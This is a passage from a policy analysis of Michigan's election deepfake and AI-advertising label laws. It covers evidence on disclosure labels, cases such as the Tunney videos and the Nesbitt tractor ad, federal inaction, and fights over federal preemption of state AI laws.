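Tsernoglou's remedy also depends on labels changing what voters believe, and the evidence that they do is thin. In *Deepfakes in Elections*, a briefing from the National Conference of State Legislatures, Underhill and Kuckuk concluded that research does not clearly show that disclosure labels work. They described the effects as small, said that the wording matters, and warned that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. They directed legislators to *In Disclaimers We Trust*, a study from New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

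Brennen, the centre's director, told Jackson that voters typically do not notice disclaimers in advertisements. However well a label is worded, it cannot correct a false belief if nobody reads it. Michigan's deepfake label partly addresses this problem by staying on screen throughout a video, but the much briefer advertising label does not.

The possible damage to the sponsor might discourage campaigns from making fakes, which Tsernoglou would presumably welcome. But a dishonest campaign could avoid that damage by leaving off the label, so only honest campaigns would suffer it. The fines are small enough that leaving off the label could be worth the risk, unless a campaign runs many unlabelled advertisements.

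Goldberg objects that most labels disclose manipulation without telling voters whether the content is false or which part of an advertisement AI produced. Michigan's deepfake label is better than most on the first point because it must make clear that the events never happened. The advertising label mentions only AI, so a viewer who sees it on a commercial with a synthetic background and a synthetic quotation cannot tell which to distrust.

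Brennen told Jackson that if lawmakers are worried about fake, deceptive content, it should not matter whether someone made it with AI, Photoshop or an actor. This is a strong criticism of the current law, which requires a label on a harmless AI-generated cornfield but not on a photograph edited by hand to show a candidate taking a bribe. It is a weaker criticism of Tsernoglou's original bill, which covered more than AI before the Senate narrowed it. But a rule against deception in general would cover far more political speech, and judges have already found narrower laws too broad.

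### The Tunney videos

The first serious test in Michigan came in December 2025, when AI-generated videos of Jason Tunney appeared online. Tunney, a conservative Saginaw lawyer who is married to a woman, was running in the Republican primary for a vacant state Senate seat. The videos showed him kissing another man and speaking in front of pro-LGBTQ messages, and a website and Facebook page presented him as the choice of an invented transgender group. Michigan News Source reported that the videos carried no label. They appeared within the 90-day window before the 3 February primary.

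The case closely resembled the one Tsernoglou had described. The videos misrepresented a candidate to the voters most likely to object, in a local race with few reporters to check the story. Tunney called them "an unlawful and deceptive attempt to influence" the primary and blamed an opponent. All three of his Republican rivals denied involvement. Tunney said the state police were investigating, while the attorney general's office said it had no investigation of its own at that point.

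Tunney later sued, accusing the defendant of damaging his reputation with the videos. MLive's *State Senate candidate Jason Tunney seeks $150000 in damages in deepfake lawsuit* described the defendant as a controversial right-wing personality. Jackson reported in July 2026 that the AI law had been used only once, when a state Senate candidate sued over a false portrayal. But the deepfake law does not provide for damages, so a claim for $150,000 would need another legal basis, such as defamation. That somewhat supports Mendez's view that older laws already help the victims of fakes.

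The label requirement did not help voters here because whoever made the videos ignored it, and the threat of jail did not deter them. The fakes did not end Tunney's candidacy, since he still ran for the seat in May, but a remedy that arrives months after the primary does little for anyone who believed the videos when voting.

### The tractor advertisement and her second thoughts

In June 2026, Aric Nesbitt's campaign for governor released an AI video of him driving a tractor towards Whitmer, who had fallen to the ground, with the words "Justice is coming". A fake version of Attorney General Dana Nessel then delivered the disclaimer, beginning "Michigan law requires me to tell you", according to Bridge Michigan. The campaign had used the compulsory label to mock another Democrat.

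Nesbitt did what Tsernoglou, speaking on the House floor, had asked campaigns to do. By her standard, he was free to be sleazy as long as voters knew what he was doing, and they did. The violence in the advertisement still shocked some viewers.

This advertisement led Tsernoglou to admit that the sponsors had never considered incitement. "That's something I would want to take a second look at," she told Bridge Michigan. She also admitted to Jackson that the sponsors had not known exactly how the technology would evolve or foreseen some of its negative uses, but she made no proposal in either remark.

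Other states offer possible models. Underhill and Kuckuk list a maximum of five years in prison in Mississippi for deepfakes intended to incite violence, and Minnesota also has a heavier penalty for intent to cause violence, according to the legal information site FindLaw. Neither law would easily apply to Nesbitt's tractor advertisement. Minnesota's covers only fakes that a reasonable person would take for real. The Supreme Court also protects advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A second look might therefore show that Michigan can do little about such an advertisement.

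Bierlein takes a more favourable view of the law's record. He told Jackson that the makers of an AI video in which several Republicans make puns on the name of Mike Cox, another candidate for governor, could easily have had the same people look very real and say things "that are serious but damning". He credits the law for avoiding that. He may be right, since the disclaimers on Nesbitt's advertisements show that at least one campaign took the rules seriously. But campaigns might have preferred broad comedy anyway, because it attracts attention online and works even if nobody believes it. The Tunney videos show that the law did not completely prevent realistic, damning videos.

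From 2024 to July 2026, state officials received just one campaign finance complaint about undisclosed AI, and the group behind that advertisement denied using any. The low number could mean that campaigns were labelling their work, or that hardly anyone was making fakes. John Sellek, a public affairs consultant in Lansing, told Bridge Michigan that there had not been many "fully faked" advertisements but that AI was increasingly "creeping into" text and graphics. Small uses like those are the hardest for voters and rivals to spot, so campaigns could also be leaving off many labels without anyone filing a complaint.

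## Why she says Michigan should not wait for Washington

Tsernoglou's main argument for acting in 2023 was that the next presidential election was about a year away, hence her two-month deadline for finishing the bills. At the October hearing, she called the threat to elections "imminent". "AI is here. Deepfakes are here. They're happening now," she told reporters afterward, according to Bridge Michigan.

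The New Hampshire robocall came after Whitmer had signed the bills but before they took effect, which supported Tsernoglou's sense of urgency. Michigan also had more at stake than most states, because control of Congress and the presidency could depend on it, as Bloomberg Law noted when the bills were signed.

A deadline is a reason to act quickly, but a US senator could have cited the same one to support a federal bill. To justify a Michigan law instead, Tsernoglou also needed to show that Washington would not act in time, or that some of the work belonged to the states anyway.

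### Who made the claim about federal delay

The claim that Washington lags behind on AI regulation appears in both 2023 press releases, but neither quotes Tsernoglou making it. In the unsigned part of the October release, Michigan House Democrats contrasted the United States with the European Union, which was close to adopting a general law on AI, and called AI regulation "something the U.S. as a whole has lagged behind on". In December they wrote, again unsigned, that Michigan aimed to lead "while the federal government lags behind". The comparison with Europe makes Michigan's effort look broader than it was, because the state's new laws dealt only with election communications.

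Tsernoglou presumably agreed with these lines, since the releases promoted her bills. But her own quotations in them are about labels, the coming election and trust in government, and she does not appear to have publicly criticized Congress or the federal regulators for delay in 2023.

Her allies were more direct. In Politico's *Onboarding AI into the workplace* (2024), Ilana Beller of Public Citizen said she did not think anyone could assume federal protections would be in place for that year's election. Michigan Public's *Bills to ban creating sexual deepfakes of real people* reports that Bierlein said in August 2025 that there had been little federal action and "we thought it was better for us to not wait around". He was talking about sexual deepfakes, on which Congress has done more than on elections. Axios reported that Congress's first law on AI deepfakes was the Take It Down Act, which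 deals with intimate images shared without consent.

### What Washington has done since 2023

In May 2023, before Michigan took up the question, Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance, to write rules on deepfake advertisements. The commissioners split 3–3 in June, according to Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023). Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, argued that the FEC had no jurisdiction and that the petitioners "should take this up with Congress", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators' Scrutiny*.

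The FEC took a first procedural step towards a rule that August. But on 19 September 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, it voted not to write one, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). Instead, it adopted an interpretation of its existing rules on fraudulent misrepresentation.

For most of the time since then, the FEC has been unable to enforce even that. It has lacked a quorum since 1 May 2025, according to its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that by 2 December 2026 the FEC had two commissioners, half the number it needs to approve enforcement, and a backlog of more than 300 cases.

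Congress has not passed a law on election deepfakes either. By November 2023 Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had proposed banning materially deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates, with exceptions for satire and parody. A Senate committee approved their Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act and two related bills on 15 May 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024). The Congressional Record shows that Klobuchar later tried to pass two of the three by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Neither became law.

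The main bill was reintroduced in March 2025 and went back to the same committee. LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) lists no action after that. In June 2026 five Democratic senators introduced another bill against false AI election media, the *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026*. It went to the same committee.

The FCC came closer to a label like Michigan's in the summer of 2024, when it proposed requiring disclosure of AI-generated content in political advertisements on the services it regulates (*Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements*, 2024). Brendan Carr, then a Republican commissioner, objected to new controls on political speech "at the eleventh hour" and said the plan echoed an initiative by the Democratic National Committee (*Statement of Commissioner Brendan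 Carr, Dissenting*, 2024). He now chairs the FCC, which never finished the rule.

In October 2026, the FCC was considering a request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

The press releases were therefore right about Washington, though "lags" was probably too mild a word. Dickerson and Carr opposed the proposed rules themselves, whereas "lags" implies that federal officials would eventually adopt some. If Michigan had waited, it would have held the 2024 and 2026 elections without a federal or state rule.

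States would still have a role if Congress acted. Michigan's secretary of state, Jocelyn Benson, went to Washington in November 2023 to support the Klobuchar bill, but also urged senators to lobby for similar laws in their home states. She said federal law had only a limited ability to regulate AI at state and local level, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The Klobuchar bill covers only federal candidates, so it would not have helped Jason Tunney in his state Senate race. Tsernoglou does not appear to have used this argument, although, unlike a complaint about delay, it would still apply after Congress passed a law.

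### How many states have acted

Many other states have since followed Michigan, but the counts vary:

| Source | Date | States | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Conference of State Legislatures, cited by Axios | August 2026 | About 29 | Election deepfake laws in effect |
| Bridge Michigan | July 2026 | At least 31 | Laws on political deepfakes or other AI-assisted advertising |
| The law firm Wiley, in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) | June 2026 | More than 30 | Any law on AI-generated media that applies to political advertising |

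The counts probably differ because the sources include different laws, since a law can be on the books without being in force. By any of these counts, most states agreed with Tsernoglou that they should not wait, but in September 2026 the Associated Press found that their laws had not stopped campaigns from running undisclosed AI advertisements (Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*).

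### The gap for federal candidates

Michigan's lawmakers meant the advertising label to cover federal campaigns, and the Associated Press described it that way in November 2023. The Michigan Department of State holds that it does not cover them. The label requirement is part of the Michigan Campaign Finance Act, and department spokeswoman Sam May told Bridge Michigan that "candidates for federal office are excluded from the definition of candidate" under that law, though the label provision itself refers to federal office.

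The deepfake rule is in a different statute, the Michigan Election Law, and expressly covers federal elections, so a deceptive fake of a US Senate candidate in the 90 days before an election could still be a crime. But under the department's reading, a candidate for Congress can run an ordinary AI-generated advertisement without the label that a candidate for governor would need.

This result is awkward for Tsernoglou because most of the fakes she and her allies used to show the danger, such as the DeSantis campaign's pictures of Trump and Fauci, came from presidential politics. Smit's complaint about the rush also applies here.

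The gap became a practical problem in June 2026. Michigan Values PAC, which had registered with the FEC a month earlier, spent $365,000 on cable advertising attacking Bridget Brink, a former ambassador to Ukraine running for Congress as a Democrat in Michigan's 7th district. The ad called her Trump's "handpicked ambassador" and appeared to show Trump with a folder bearing her picture.

A Lansing resident whom Brink's campaign identified as a supporter complained to the state that the committee had used AI without saying so. Michigan Advance's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026) reports that its journalists ran the advertisement through two detection tools. One rated it as probably human-made, and the other found no strong signs of AI. Such tools make mistakes, but these results are consistent with the committee's later denial that it had used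 AI.

For the complaint to succeed, the state must first decide that the label requirement covers spending on a federal race. In July the department told Bridge Michigan that it had not decided whether the law covers other spending on federal races, so an outside group could have duties that a candidate does not. The complainant must then show that AI made the picture, because Michigan does not require a label if someone pasted Brink's face onto the folder by hand. The department does not appear to have announced a decision.

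Brink could not expect much help from Washington either, because no federal rule required an AI label on the advertisement and the FEC could not have approved an enforcement action. Michigan could amend its definition of a candidate to cover federal candidates, but federal campaign finance law overrides some state rules on federal races, so a court might still refuse to apply the state's label requirement to them.

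### The complaint about a patchwork

With about 30 states making their own rules, anyone who advertises across state lines has to follow several at once. The same video might need specific wording in Michigan and be illegal in Minnesota during certain weeks. According to Broadcast Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Ads*, the biggest difficulty for media companies is that obligations differ by state.

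Some supporters of regulation dislike the patchwork of state laws too. Klobuchar, who wanted Congress to add a national rule, said in 2024 that "we cannot rely on a patchwork of state laws and voluntary commitments" (quoted in Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills*, 2024). The Trump administration has argued for overriding state laws because 50 different sets of rules would stifle innovation, according to *State AGs send letter to Congress on AI regulations*, a notice from NIADA, a car dealers' trade association.

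Tsernoglou's fullest statement on Washington came in late 2025, when she responded to the administration's effort to preempt state AI laws. In Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts*, she rejected the idea that AI companies cannot keep up with different state laws. She said the rules seen "across all 50 states" were bans on sexual images made without consent and "bans on AI being used to purposefully deceive voters, seniors, and children". She accused the federal government of caring more about protecting "big tech CEOs" than the public.

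Part of this is wrong. Only about 30 states had election deepfake laws even by the middle of 2026, and Michigan's own law is not a ban. A shared purpose also doesn't solve the practical problem, because two states that both want to protect voters can still require different labels. A better answer would have been that Michigan's election rules apply to the people who make and distribute political messages, not to the companies that build AI models. Complying takes up a few seconds of a campaign's video and requires almost nothing of AI developers.

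### Attempts to block state AI laws

Since 2025 the question has been whether Washington will let Michigan act, rather than whether Michigan should wait for Washington. Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 a House committee added a provision to the federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. State laws on elections and deepfakes were among those at risk, according to Kiowa County Press' *US House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years*.

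Attorney General Dana Nessel joined 38 others in a letter opposing the provision. Her press release, *AG Nessel Joins Coalition Opposing Moratorium to Prohibit State AI Regulations* (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2025), mentioned Michigan's restrictions on AI in political campaigns, which the letter did not. In the release, she called it "irresponsible and dangerous" to take away states' power to act, particularly while no federal protections existed. Her office described the ban as covering any state law addressing AI and mentioned no exemption for elections.

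The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Tsernoglou and Bierlein then wrote to Michigan's members of Congress, asking them to reject any later version. In Michigan House Democrats' *Tsernoglou Looks for Answers on Concerning AI Language in Federal Bill* (2025), Tsernoglou applauded the Senate and said state and local policymakers still need to be able to respond to new problems as AI improves. The release gave sexual deepfakes, not election advertisements, as its example of what Michigan was trying to regulate.

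Supporters of a ban tried again that autumn to include it in the annual defence bill. Nessel and a bipartisan group of attorneys general objected, and Congress again left the ban out, according to the Ohio General Assembly's *H. C. R. No. 31*. In December Trump signed an order seeking to limit state AI regulation. Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* that Carr had announced the FCC would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. A standard for models might not conflict with a requirement to label campaign advertisements, but broadcasters and AI companies would have a reason to argue that it did.

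A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 was narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Michigan's election laws regulate how people use AI, so they would probably survive such a clause. More than 200 state lawmakers still opposed the preemption language, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge laws in court that Congress had not meant to affect (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

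On elections, the states have a good argument against all these proposals. Preemption makes most sense when a federal rule replaces the state ones, and there is no federal rule on election deepfakes. A federal override of Michigan's law would leave voters with little protection beyond older laws on fraud, defamation and robocalls.

### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats will control the new Senate, which should help bills like Klobuchar's. But pending bills expire with the old Congress, and she will not be there to reintroduce hers. Skinner (2026) reported in *Amy Klobuchar exits Senate* that Minnesota elected Klobuchar governor in November and that she leaves the Senate in January. Any bill that passes would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

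The FEC may regain its quorum sooner. On 1 December a Senate committee sent two Republican nominees to the full Senate, and Greenwood expected senators to confirm them before Democrats take over. But the commission would then have only four members, two from each party, and enforcement requires four votes, so they would all have to agree. They would also inherit the backlog, in which nearly a third of the cases are close to the five-year time limit.

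A broad AI bill could matter more to Michigan than either of these. If Democrats and the White House agree on national safety rules, they may preempt state laws as part of the deal. The effect on Tsernoglou's laws would then depend on whether Congress overrides all state AI laws, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, or only those on how companies develop models.
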